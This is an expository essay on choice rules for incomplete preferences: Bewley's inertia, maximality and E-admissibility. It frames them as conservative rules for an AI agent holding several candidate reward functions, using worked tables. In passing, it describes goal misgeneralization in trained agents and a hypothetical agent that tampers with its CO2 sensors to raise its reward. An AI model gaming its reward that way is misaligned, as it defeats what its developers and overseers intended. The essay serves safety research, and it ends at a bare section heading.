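# Incomplete preferences, status-quo inertia and E-admissibility as conservative rules for an agent unsure of its reward

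## An agent with several candidate rewards and no way to rank them

Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked. Someone may find neither of two options better and still not regard them as equally good. Standard decision theory excludes this with the completeness axiom, under which one option in every pair is better or the two are equally good. But John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who axiomatized expected utility theory, thought it "very dubious" whether completeness should be treated as valid, as *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) recounts. Robert Aumann, who in 1962 first developed the theory systematically without the axiom, found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

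Economists, philosophers and statisticians have since worked out rules for choosing when preferences are incomplete. Under Truman Bewley's inertia rule, which *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) summarises, a chooser leaves a default option only for an alternative it definitely prefers. Peter Walley's maximality and Isaac Levi's E-admissibility need no default. All three rules matter for AI safety because an AI agent can end up with several possible goals that all fit its training but conflict in new situations. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that an AI assistant must be able to handle incomplete preferences to stay under human supervision.

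### How training leaves several rewards standing

A reward function assigns a number to each situation, and developers train an agent by reinforcing whatever behaviour earns higher numbers. A problem arises when the training data do not determine which function the developers meant. Stuart Armstrong's example is an AI that talks with people one at a time. After each conversation, the person clicks either "I'm happy with that interaction" or a button expressing disappointment, and the developers record a reward of 1 for the happy click and 0 for the other. Later the AI becomes able to detect whether the person smiled, and it finds that smiles in its old data matched the reward almost perfectly. The developers could therefore have been rewarding either clicks or smiles.

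As long as the people who smile are also the people who click, it doesn't matter which one the AI pursues, because pursuing one brings the other. Then the AI meets people who smile but leave before answering the survey, and bored people who click at random. The two explanations now assign different rewards to the same conversation, and the AI can't tell from the old data which is correct.

This is reward splintering, in which features that were correlated in training stop being correlated, so that several rewards fit the old data but conflict in new cases. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, attribute it to nearly every concept outside mathematics being a label for a bundle of correlated features. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because the other features of death followed. A police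 AI using that definition today would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Medical progress broke that correlation, but an agent can also break one by its own actions. For example, an agent rewarded for a low carbon dioxide reading can tamper with the sensors so that the reading no longer tracks the level in the air.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this idea in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every condition used in training (a policy is a rule for acting on what the agent observes). Their example is an agent that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, "say whether the code works" and "say what the engineer would say" lead to the same answers until the agent meets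 a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot. They prove that if the environment is ambiguous between two objectives, and these diverge badly enough outside it, then a training method that may produce any agent that performs optimally in training may also produce one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere.

More feedback of the same kind does not always help. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds that share the same features and true reward but differ in layout. Even with unlimited and idealised feedback, teaching in one world leaves a strictly larger set of candidate rewards than teaching in the other, because the routes available in the first world do not vary the features in all the ways that matter to the reward.

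This problem occurs in trained agents. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that, in two simulated tasks involving a piece of cheese, agents scored highly on levels where the intended goal and a proxy for it coincided. Where the two differed, the agents were still skilled enough to pursue the proxy, although the experimenters never used the proxy in training.

Such an agent has in effect settled on one reward, possibly the wrong one. An agent could instead keep every reward function that fits what it has learned as a candidate. It then has to act without knowing which candidate its developers had in mind. Producing a good list of candidates is itself a hard problem, but the decision rules take the list as given.

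### Options as lists of values

When an agent has several candidate rewards r₁, …, rₙ, each option has a value under each candidate. An option x leads to various outcomes with various probabilities, and its expected value under rᵢ, written vᵢ(x), is the average of rᵢ over those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The list (v₁(x), …, vₙ(x)) contains everything the candidates imply about x.

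Option x dominates option y when vᵢ(x) > vᵢ(y) for every i, that is, when every candidate gives x a strictly higher expected value.

Take an agent with two candidates and five options, where N is doing nothing.

| Option | Value under candidate 1 | Value under candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | -2 |
| B | -2 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 |
| N (do nothing) | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but they could describe Armstrong's case. If candidate 1 rewards clicks and candidate 2 rewards smiles, A might be nagging people until they click, B might be entertaining them so well that they forget the survey, and C might be having an ordinary, helpful conversation that produces a modest number of both.

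C dominates D, and both dominate N. The table has no other cases of dominance. A has the highest value under candidate 1 and the lowest under candidate 2, so it neither dominates nor is dominated by any other option. The same holds for B with the candidates reversed.

Suppose the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first dominates the second. Its preferences then rank only three of the ten pairs, so they are incomplete. Economists often represent incomplete preferences in this way. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, builds on a 2004 result by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok and describes such preferences as the rankings on which every member of a family of complete preferences agrees. Leonetti's relation requires only that one option's value be at least as high as the other's under every member of the family, whereas dominance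 requires it to be strictly higher. The two can differ only where some candidate scores two options equally, which never happens in the table.

### Incomparable options and equal options

An agent might also lack a preference between two options because they are equally good. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to tell the two situations apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains it with an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist and neither career seems better. If the careers were equally good, a slightly improved legal career, perhaps with a somewhat higher salary, would have to be better than the musical one. To many people it does not seem better, so they conclude that the original careers were not equal.

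*The shutdown problem* uses the test to define indifference and preferential gaps for artificial agents. An agent is indifferent between two lotteries (options whose outcomes depend on known probabilities) if it lacks a preference between them and every sweetening or souring of either would give it one. A sweetening is any lottery that the agent prefers to the original. If the agent lacks a preference and some sweetening or souring would still not give it one, it has a preferential gap.

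The test is easy to run on lists of values. If two options both have the list (3, 3), adding 0.1 to each entry of one makes it dominate the other, so the agent was indifferent between them. Improving A in the same way, from (10, -2) to (10.1, -1.9), leaves A and B unranked because B is still far ahead under candidate 2. A and B are incomparable, meaning that neither dominates the other and a small improvement to one need not change that. A would have to gain more than 12 points under candidate 2 before it dominated B.

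The table also contains an example. C is D with 2 added under each candidate, yet A is incomparable with both. Ordinary preferences rule this out because they satisfy negative transitivity, which Benavoli and colleagues state as follows: if x is preferred to y, then for any third option z, either x is preferred to z or z is preferred to y. Here C is preferred to D, but C is not preferred to A and A is not preferred to D.

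A chooser with one utility function and imprecise perception can look much the same. Benavoli and colleagues model a person who cannot tell two options apart when their utilities differ by no more than a threshold σ, and they distinguish this from incomparability, which comes from having several utilities. A tiny improvement to one option may not change this person's choice either, so the small-improvement test distinguishes the cases only if it also measures how large an improvement is needed. If the person cannot tell two options apart, improving either one by more than 2σ will always make them prefer it. For the agent with several candidate rewards, the improvement needed to settle the choice between A and B is as large as the disagreement between the candidates, which has no fixed limit.

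Philosophers dispute what the small-improvement argument shows about value. Some hold that Raz's careers are comparable but that we lack the knowledge to compare them, and others attribute the difficulty to vagueness in the word "better". The agent does not need to settle this dispute. One of its candidate rewards may well be correct, in which case its incomparability is a form of ignorance, but the list of values is the same either way and the agent still has to choose.

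### From sets of probabilities to sets of rewards

The literature developed these decision rules mainly for a different kind of doubt, in which a person knows what they want but not how likely each outcome is. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, uses a coin whose chance of landing heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and a second pays the reverse. At a 28% chance of heads their expected values are 1.12 and 2.88, and at 70% they are 2.8 and 1.2, so neither bet is better across the whole range. The first bet does beat a third, which pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. Its expected value is higher at both ends of the range (1.12 against about 0.93, and 2.8 against 2.78) and everywhere in between, because expected value changes linearly with the probability.

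Each bet here has a list of values, one for every admissible probability. If we instead fix the probabilities and vary the reward function, the list has one value for every candidate reward. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls the two sources of incompleteness "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes", and separately characterises the model with a single probability distribution and many utilities. An agent could be unsure of both at once, and *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) describes representations that pair probabilities with utilities. The definitions of maximality and E-admissibility carry over directly to rewards. Benavoli and colleagues define one choice rule by dominance between lists and another by being best on at least one entry, and note that for bets these coincide with maximality and E-admissibility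 respectively.

Troffaes measures every payoff on a single fixed scale of utility, so 1.12 and 2.88 are amounts of the same thing even though they belong to different probabilities. Candidate rewards need not share a scale. A 10 under the click reward and a 10 under the smile reward are amounts of different things, and the training data may not show how many clicks a smile is worth.

### Why dominance needs no exchange rate

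Dominance survives this difficulty. Suppose someone rescales candidate i, multiplying it by a positive number a and adding a constant b. The expected value of every option changes in step, from vᵢ(x) to a·vᵢ(x) + b. The gap between two options becomes

a·vᵢ(x) + b − (a·vᵢ(y) + b) = a·(vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y)),

which has the same sign as before. Dominance depends only on those signs, one candidate at a time, so each candidate can have its own unit and its own zero point without affecting which options dominate which. Leonetti proves a more general result, for countably many outcomes: two sets of utility functions that yield the same preferences must generate the same larger set once one adds in all positive rescalings, added constants, weighted averages and limits of these.

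Methods that combine the candidates lack this protection. Adding the table's two columns gives A and B 8 points each and C 6. Multiplying candidate 1's values by ten doesn't change its ranking of the options, but it changes the totals to 98 for A, -10 for B and 33 for C. Choosing the option with the highest minimum value is also sensitive to rescaling. With the original numbers, this rule selects C, whose lowest value is 3. If 20 is subtracted from every value under candidate 1, the rule selects A, whose lowest value is then -10, compared with -17 for C.

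The protection covers changes to a reward function's units and zero point, but not arbitrary stretching. Suppose a candidate gives a guaranteed outcome 3 points, and the alternative is an even chance of 0 or 5, which is worth 2.5. Squaring the candidate's score for each outcome changes the comparison to 9 against 12.5, which reverses the ranking. Each candidate must therefore specify how to weigh risks, even if nobody knows how to weigh the candidates against each other.

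The obvious alternative to dominance is to give each candidate a probability of being correct and maximise the average. This ranks every pair of options, and it seems sound for an agent with trustworthy probabilities and a common unit. But when every candidate fits the data equally well, the data provide neither a common unit nor, by themselves, a reason to favour one candidate over another. A designer could supply weights from outside, say by favouring simpler reward functions, but would still have to choose the units, and that choice can decide the outcome, as the sums above illustrate. An agent that relies on dominance avoids these choices but leaves seven pairs unranked.

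The agent still has to act when it faces those pairs, and the rules of Bewley, Walley and Levi differ in how they get from a partial ranking to a choice. Whether any of these rules would make an agent suitably cautious depends on which options it permits, what default action it needs, if any, and who or what determines that default, and what happens to its recommendations as new options become available and new candidate rewards are added.

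## Bewley's inertia rule: keep the default unless something is better on every view

Truman Bewley turned to incomplete preferences out of "exasperation and defeat" after failing to explain rigid wages and long-term contracts with the usual tools of economics. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), which had circulated since 1986, also notes that people disagree constantly but seldom bet against each other outside casinos and racetracks. This is puzzling under the standard theory, in which people act as if they had a precise probability for every event. If two people with the same aims and information make different decisions, they must have different probabilities, so they should be willing to bet against each other.

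Bewley's explanation uses a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. Someone facing uncertainty may have a range of probabilities in mind and accept a bet only if it looks good under every probability in that range. Bewley turned this into a theory by removing completeness from the standard axioms and adding an assumption about what people do when they cannot rank their options.

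### From the axioms to a set of probabilities

Bewley started from a version of expected utility theory by Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, in which options are gambles that pay different amounts in different states of the world. In the simplest case the payoffs are already in units of utility and there are finitely many states, so a gamble is just a list of numbers, one for each state. Bewley kept essentially all the axioms except completeness. The main ones are:

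- Preferences are transitive, and nobody prefers a gamble to itself.
- People prefer a gamble that pays at least as much in every state and more in some state.
- If someone prefers one gamble to another, a small enough change to the better gamble leaves the preference intact.
- Someone who prefers y to z also prefers a mixture of y and x to the same mixture of z and x, and vice versa (independence).

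Two further axioms deal with preferences after learning that some event has occurred, and with events whose probabilities everyone knows.

Bewley's Theorem 1 shows that anyone who satisfies these axioms has a closed, convex set Π of probability distributions over the states, such that they prefer x to y exactly when

E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π.

Here E_π[x] is the expected value of x under the distribution π. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, and "convex" means it includes every weighted average of its members. If Π has only one member, the preferences are complete and the theorem reduces to ordinary expected utility.

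The proof is geometric. Independence implies that someone prefers x to y exactly when they prefer the difference x − y to a payoff of zero in every state. We can therefore recover all of the person's preferences from one set K, the gambles they prefer to zero. The axioms imply that mixing two gambles in K, or scaling one up or down, gives another gamble in K, so K is a convex cone, a wedge spreading out from the origin. They also imply that K contains every gamble that has some gains and no losses, but not the origin.

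A separation theorem due to Hermann Minkowski shows that any gamble outside an open convex cone like K can be separated from it by a flat boundary through the origin, with all of K on one side. Each such boundary corresponds to a list of weights, one per state, that gives every gamble in K a positive weighted sum. Because K contains all gambles with only gains, none of the weights can be negative, and dividing them by their total turns them into probabilities. Π is the set of all these probability lists, and a gamble belongs to K exactly when its expected value is positive under every one of them.

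When a coin's chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%, as before, a bet that wins 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails has an expected value of 0.12 at 28% and 1.8 at 70%, so Bewley's chooser prefers it to not betting. If the prize is only 2, the expected value runs from -0.16 to 1.1, and the chooser does not prefer the bet. The opposite side of this bet has an expected value of 0.16 at 28% and -1.1 at 70%, so the chooser does not prefer that either. Two people who follow Bewley's rule will bet with each other only if the lowest probability one of them gives to an event exceeds the highest probability the other gives it.

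When the doubt is about values, the corresponding rule replaces the set of probabilities with a set of utility functions, or here of candidate rewards. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, trace this version to Aumann. As with probabilities, adding mixtures of the candidates to the set leaves dominance unchanged, because if x has a higher expected value than y under each of two candidates, it also does under any mixture of them.

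### Adding inertia

When preferences are incomplete, some options are incomparable, and Bewley notes that choices among them would be arbitrary without a further assumption. His inertia assumption is that there is a status quo, and that a person stays with it unless they prefer an alternative. He also assumes that people never choose a dominated option.

For an agent with a default action d and a finite list of options, these assumptions give a simple procedure:

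1. Compare every option with d under each candidate reward.
2. If no option dominates d, keep d.
3. If some options do, choose one of them that no available option dominates.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example has N, doing nothing, as its default and must choose one of the five options rather than toss a coin between them. A is worth (10, -2) and B is worth (-2, 10), so each is worse than N under one candidate and the agent rejects both. C, at (3, 3), and D, at (1, 1), are better than N under both candidates. Since C also dominates D, the agent chooses C.

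The size of the gains and losses doesn't matter. An option worth (1,000, -0.01) would fail, while one worth (0.01, 0.01) would pass. An option worth (10, 0) would also fail, because it only ties with N under candidate 2. If C and D were unavailable, the agent would do nothing, however high A scored under candidate 1. If A were the default, the agent would keep it, since nothing in the table dominates it. The rule favours whichever option is the default, so its safety depends on which option that is.

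The third step can leave several options. Suppose the agent could also choose E, worth (2, 6). C and E both dominate N and neither dominates the other, so Bewley's rule allows either. *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva, 2008) adds a way to choose between them. Bewley assumed incomplete preferences and inertia, whereas Ortoleva derives the incomplete ranking from axioms, including one that people favour an option more when it is their status quo. In this model, a person leaves the status quo only for something better under every probability distribution in their set, then ranks the options that pass by combining each one's expected utilities into a single score. The status quo doesn't affect this ranking, just as having pet food as the default meal should not affect whether someone prefers a French or an Italian restaurant.

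An agent with candidate rewards could do the same, but its choice between C and E would then depend on the exchange rate between the candidates. A bad exchange rate does limited damage because every remaining option is better than the default under every candidate.

### Is inertia rational?

Bewley argues that inertia does not follow from incomplete preferences. A person who cannot rank the default against an alternative has no reason to prefer either, and he says it would be "equally rational" to choose the alternative. He calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality."

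This claim rests on Bewley's view that a rational person does the best they can, using reason and the available information, to further their own interests and values. If these favour one option, the person should choose it, but otherwise any choice is consistent with rationality, including habitually keeping the default. He contrasts this with a common view in economics that every choice reveals a preference. On that view, inertia would show that the person prefers the default, so there would be no incomparability to explain.

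Bewley offers practical reasons for inertia. It saves people from continually revising their plans, and it lets them ignore many new alternatives. It also blocks a standard argument that people with incomplete preferences can be exploited through a series of trades. These are reasons to adopt inertia, but they do not show that a person without it is making a mistake.

Likewise, giving an artificial agent several candidate rewards and a rule against dominated options does not make it cautious. A is undominated in the table, so the agent could still choose it. The caution comes from inertia, which a designer would have to add and justify separately, for example by arguing that doing nothing is easier to correct than nagging people for clicks.

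### When the agent can see new options coming

The status quo is less clear when the agent faces a lifetime of choices instead of the single choice considered so far. Bewley gives one version of inertia for alternatives that come as a complete surprise, where the default is whatever the person had already planned, and another for alternatives the person foresees.

In this second version, the person chooses a plan at the start that covers every contingency. New actions become available in each period, and one of them is always to ignore the rest. A plan is inert if it uses a period's new actions only when, judged from that moment, using them dominates following the same plan without them. Ideally the plan would also be undominated as a whole. Bewley remarks that "trivial examples" show that sometimes no plan is both inert and undominated.

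Options A and B are such an example. Suppose the agent knows in advance that it can do A on Monday and B on Tuesday, and adds up the rewards from the two days.

| Plan | Total under candidate 1 | Total under candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing on both days | 0 | 0 |
| A on Monday only | 10 | -2 |
| B on Tuesday only | -2 | 10 |
| A on Monday, B on Tuesday | 8 | 8 |

Doing both A and B dominates doing nothing, because under each candidate one action gains 10 and the other loses 2. But an inert agent will never do both. On Tuesday, whatever happened on Monday, B changes the totals by -2 and +10, so the agent declines it. Since B will not follow, doing A on Monday changes the totals by +10 and -2, so the agent declines that too. Randomising does not help, because doing B with some probability shrinks both changes in proportion and still leaves a loss under one candidate. The only inert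 plan is therefore to do nothing on both days, which is dominated by doing both.

If someone had offered the two actions as a package, worth (8, 8), the agent would have taken it, even over C. An inert agent's behaviour therefore depends on how its choices are divided into separate decisions.

Bewley's Theorem 3 gives conditions that rule out this conflict by guaranteeing that some plan is both inert and undominated. Total reward must be the sum of the rewards from each period's actions, and actions in one period must not affect the rewards from actions in another. The uncertainties must also be independent in the sense that, if we pick an admissible probability distribution for each period's rewards separately, the set Π contains a joint distribution that combines them independently. The theorem also requires a technical condition on how states are distinguished.

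The proof builds the plan one period at a time. If ignoring a period's new actions is undominated within that period, the plan ignores them. Otherwise it uses an undominated way of acting that dominates ignoring them. This makes the plan inert. A separation argument like the one behind Theorem 1 then shows that each period has an admissible distribution under which the plan's choice is best. Independence lets us combine these distributions into one under which the whole plan is best, so no other plan dominates it.

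The Monday and Tuesday example fails at the last step. Let w be the weight on candidate 1 in a mixture of the two candidates. Skipping A is best only if 10w − 2(1 − w) is at most zero, so w must be at most 1/6. Skipping B is best only if w is at least 5/6. Each refusal is best under some mixture, but no single mixture makes both best.

Now suppose that the two days raise separate questions about the reward, and that every combination of answers is a candidate. A and B are then each worth 10 or -2, and doing both is worth 20, 8 or -4. Doing both therefore no longer dominates doing nothing, and the conflict disappears.

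This is a serious limitation for an agent unsure of its reward. Bewley's condition is plausible for a person facing unrelated investments, but an agent that doesn't know whether its developers meant to reward clicks or smiles faces the same question in every conversation. Its gains and losses will often offset each other across decisions, and it will miss this if it judges each decision separately.

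### A stricter rule: the worst case must beat the default's best case

Some economists have proposed an even more conservative standard. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, which absorbed an earlier paper by Echenique, Pomatto and Vinson, study people who abandon a status quo only if the new option's lowest expected value exceeds the status quo's highest. They allow different sets of probabilities for the two options, so that, for example, a new medical treatment could face a wider range of scenarios than an established one. With the same candidate rewards on both sides, x replaces the default d only if

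minᵢ vᵢ(x) > maxⱼ vⱼ(d).

Requiring an option's worst value to exceed the default's best value is equivalent to Bewley's test when the default has the same value under every candidate. Here the default, N, is worth zero under both candidates, so an option passes either test exactly when all its values are above zero. C and D pass, while A and B fail.

The two rules can lead to different choices when the default's value varies between candidates. Suppose the default is worth (1, 6) and a new option is worth (3, 8). The new option is 2 points better under both candidates, so an agent following Bewley's rule switches. An agent following the stricter rule keeps the default, because the new option's worst value, 3, is below the default's best, 6. It would switch to an option worth (7, 7).

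The stricter rule describes a person who knows the range of results each option might bring but cannot compare the options scenario by scenario, so it can refuse an improvement that every candidate endorses. Echenique and colleagues apply it to second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true valuation is at least as good as any other bid whatever the other bidders do, but people often bid differently. Someone who imagines weak competition when considering a high bid and strong competition when considering a truthful one may not see the advantage of bidding truthfully. Echenique and colleagues also prove that a person who follows the stricter rule and respects dominance state by state must be an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

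An artificial agent that can evaluate both options under the same candidate has little reason to adopt this rule. The rule makes it harder to leave the default, but it can put weaker limits on what the agent chooses instead. Starting from N, options worth (1, 4) and (2, 5) both pass. The rule does not rank them, because the second option's lowest value, 2, is less than the first's highest, 4. An agent relying on the rule alone could therefore choose (1, 4), which is worse under both candidates.

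Unlike Bewley's rule, the stricter rule also needs a common scale. Echenique and colleagues' setting has one, because a single utility function applies under every probability distribution. With candidate rewards, subtracting 5 from all of candidate 2's scores turns the default (1, 6) into (1, 1) and the new option (3, 8) into (3, 3), and the agent now switches under the stricter rule. If we shift each candidate's scores so that the default is always worth zero, the stricter rule's test for leaving the default becomes the same as Bewley's.

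### Do people have incomplete preferences?

Bewley also meant his theory to describe people, and economists have tried to test it. Incomplete preferences are hard to detect from choices alone, since someone who has to choose will pick something. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, gave participants 21 choices between two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. Drawing a ball of their chosen colour won them 15 euros. The mix in one urn was known and changed by five balls from one choice to the next, while the mix in the other was fixed but unknown. Participants could also say they were indifferent and let a fair random device decide.

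Someone with a single estimate for the unknown urn should be indifferent at most once, when the known urn matches the estimate. About half of the participants chose the random device repeatedly. Hardly anyone did so in a control experiment that replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, so simple mistakes are an unlikely explanation. But some models of complete preferences allow people to like randomising as a hedge, so Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added a second experiment to separate these models from incompleteness.

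*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) tests a much broader class of complete preferences. Its 218 participants bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each bet, they also stated what chance of winning the same prize would be worth as much, and they could answer with a range. Participants gave at least one range in 41% of rounds, and in 43% of those rounds no complete preference that allows for hedging could explain their answers. Ranges were more common for pairs of rectangles (54%) than for pairs of squares (32%), although participants picked the larger shape about equally often in both cases. Harder comparisons between several features seem to produce incomparability even when they do not produce more errors.

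Both experiments concern doubts about facts. Nielsen and Rigotti come closer to the case of an agent with several candidate rewards, because they also looked for doubts about values. More than 1,300 people compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb, and could say that they didn't know which they preferred. To discourage careless answers, the researchers used each person's rankings to predict their choice in a new question and paid them according to that prediction. In the main sample, 39% said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. Among people who were certain of the probability, 36% still reported incomparability, compared with 43% of the others. Telling people the probability also made little difference. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that unclear tastes, here about risk, matter more than unclear beliefs. Halevy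 and colleagues object that the payment scheme does not guarantee honest answers, and that people who wanted to randomise could not get the prediction method to do it for them.

There is also some evidence on the other side. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the investment choices of 154 people who did not know the probabilities of two of three possible outcomes. They found these choices as consistent with maximising some utility function as those of people in a matching experiment with known probabilities. If uncertainty left people unable to rank many investments, one might expect their choices to be less consistent. However, participants had to choose an investment every time, and a person with incomplete preferences could do so consistently by following a rule of thumb.

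None of these experiments gave participants a status quo, so they test incompleteness rather than inertia. Sautua (2016), in *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*, tested inertia by offering people a choice between two gambles, one of which was their status quo. Many kept the status quo, and fear of regret was as important a reason as indecision caused by unknown probabilities. Keeping a default is therefore not good evidence by itself that people cannot rank the alternatives.

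## Two rules that need no default: maximality and E-admissibility

Bewley's rule gives an agent no guidance without a default action, but two other rules don't need one. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility (the E stands for "expectation") in 1974, and the statistician Peter Walley set out maximality in a 1991 book. Both rules exclude some options and let the agent choose any of the rest.

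### Definitions for sets of probabilities

Suppose a person knows what they want but allows for a set Π of probability distributions. An option is maximal if no other available option has a higher expected value under every distribution in Π. It is E-admissible if its expected value is at least as high as that of every other available option under at least one distribution in Π. If Π has only one member, both rules reduce to maximising expected utility.

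De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, writes the definitions in a form that differs only in word order:

- Maximality: for every rival y, there is some π in Π with E_π[x] ≥ E_π[y].
- E-admissibility: there is some π in Π such that, for every rival y, E_π[x] ≥ E_π[y].

Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, compare the members of Π to a committee of experts. An option is E-admissible if at least one expert ranks it first or joint first. It is maximal if, for each rival option, at least one expert ranks it at least as high as that rival, and this can be a different expert for each rival.

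Troffaes illustrates maximality with six bets on the coin from earlier, whose chance of landing heads lies between 28% and 70%.

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Maximal? | E-admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | No | No |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 4.1 | -0.3 | No | No |

Bet 2 has the highest expected value if the chance of heads is below 40%, bet 3 if it is between 40% and two-thirds, and bet 1 if it is above two-thirds. These three are therefore E-admissible. Bet 1 dominates bet 6, and bet 5 dominates bet 4.

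The two rules differ on bet 5, which pays a guaranteed 2.35. No single bet is better across the whole range, so bet 5 is maximal. But bet 2 is worth more than 2.35 whenever the chance of heads is below about 41%, and bet 3 is worth more whenever it is above 35%. Some other bet is therefore better whatever the true probability, so bet 5 is not E-admissible. E-admissibility thus excludes the bet with the highest worst-case expected value, which a pessimist would choose.

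### From uncertain facts to conflicting values

Levi applied his approach to conflicts between values as well as to doubts about facts. In *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) denies that a person's values always combine into a single ranking. People often have to act before resolving a conflict between their values, and he argues that a rational act then need only be "admissible" rather than optimal.

The chapter *Choice and Foreknowledge* (1986) defines the corresponding rule, V-admissibility. A person's moral principles, loyalties, interests and other commitments rule out some ways of evaluating the options, and Levi calls the set of permissible ones a value structure. An option is V-admissible if it ranks best under at least one evaluation in that set.

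The next chapter, *Value Structures*, gives the example of Jones, who owes Smith money and can pay in cash, pay by cheque or not pay. If Jones accepts an obligation to repay debts, every permissible evaluation ranks both forms of payment above not paying. The obligation leaves the ranking of cash and cheque open rather than making them equally good, so some permissible evaluations may put cash first and others the cheque. Both forms of payment would then be V-admissible, but not paying would not be.

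An agent's training can constrain its reward as the debt constrains Jones, by excluding many reward functions but leaving several. Troffaes (2012), in *Finite Approximations to Coherent Choice*, defines E-admissibility in a way that covers doubt about both probabilities and utilities. Given any set of pairs, each a probability distribution and a utility function, an option is E-admissible if it maximises expected utility under at least one pair. If every pair has the same probabilities, only the utilities vary, and the definition becomes a rule for choosing under several candidate reward functions.

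### Definitions for sets of rewards

Let vᵢ(x) again be the expected value of option x under candidate i. The definitions become:

- x is maximal if no available y has vᵢ(y) > vᵢ(x) for every i.
- x is E-admissible over the listed candidates if, for some i, vᵢ(x) ≥ vᵢ(y) for every available y.
- x is E-admissible over all mixtures if there are non-negative weights w₁, …, wₙ, summing to one, such that Σ wᵢvᵢ(x) ≥ Σ wᵢvᵢ(y) for every available y.

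Maximality needs only one definition because adding mixtures to the candidates does not affect dominance.

In the earlier table of five options, C dominates D and doing nothing, so neither rule permits them. A is worth (10, -2), B (-2, 10) and C (3, 3). No option dominates any of these three, so they are all maximal.

A is best under candidate 1 and B under candidate 2, so both are E-admissible. C is not E-admissible, because it is not best under either candidate or any mixture of them. With weight w on candidate 1, A is worth 12w − 2 and B is worth 10 − 12w. These values add up to 8, so the better of the two is worth at least 4, whereas C is always worth 3.

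For the same table, with doing nothing as the default, Bewley's rule selects C, maximality permits A, B and C, and E-admissibility permits only A and B. Bewley's rule never selects a dominated option, so its choice is always maximal, but that choice need not be E-admissible.

### Listed candidates or all their mixtures?

Allowing mixtures of the candidates can make a good enough compromise E-admissible. Suppose we replace C with F, which is worth (5, 5). F is still not best under either listed candidate, so it is not E-admissible over those alone. But with equal weights, A and B are each worth 4 and F is worth 5. F is best whenever the weight on candidate 1 is between 5/12 and 7/12, so it is E-admissible over all mixtures.

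In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi (2006) argues for including all the mixtures. He imagines two leaders, George and Tony, who must agree on a policy for the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course first, a phased withdrawal second and leaving at once last, while Tony has the opposite ranking. They value the possible outcomes the same way but disagree about how likely each is. If their two probability judgments are the only permissible ones, a phased withdrawal can never come out best, even if both men think it is a good compromise.

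One of Levi's arguments is that any weighted average of the two judgments preserves every comparison on which George and Tony agree, so their agreement gives no reason to exclude any average. He thinks people should keep an open mind about judgments they have no reason to exclude. The argument also applies to candidate rewards, since every mixture of them preserves the comparisons on which they all agree.

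He also argues that if two people disagree about a fact and both accept that one of them is right, they need not consider a third possibility. But George and Tony disagree about probjudgments of probability, which he says are neither true nor false, so intermediate judgments may be permissible too. This argument is weaker for an agent unsure of its reward. Armstrong's developers may have meant to reward either clicks or smiles, and in that case they did not mean to reward a blend of the two.

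But a mixture can also describe doubt about which candidate is correct. If an agent thinks candidate 1 is correct with probability w, and the rewards share a scale, its expected reward is the mixture with weight w on candidate 1. Considering all mixtures then means allowing every value of w.

This approach also avoids the problem of exchange rates. If we multiply candidate 1 by ten, equal weights on the rescaled candidates rank the options just as weights of 10/11 and 1/11 did on the original ones. Rescaling changes which weights produce each ranking, but the full set of mixtures still produces the same rankings and therefore the same E-admissible options. If a designer admits only some of the mixtures, say those with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, rescaling can change which options are E-admissible.

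George and Tony may disagree about values as well as probabilities. Levi recounts that Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, in this case, the only averages of the two men's expected utilities that preserve all their shared comparisons are those that give all the weight to one man. Levi responds that they should consider four points of view, pairing each man's probabilities with each man's values. He then averages the probabilities and the values separately. An agent unsure of both the facts and its reward could do the same.

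### Every E-admissible option is maximal

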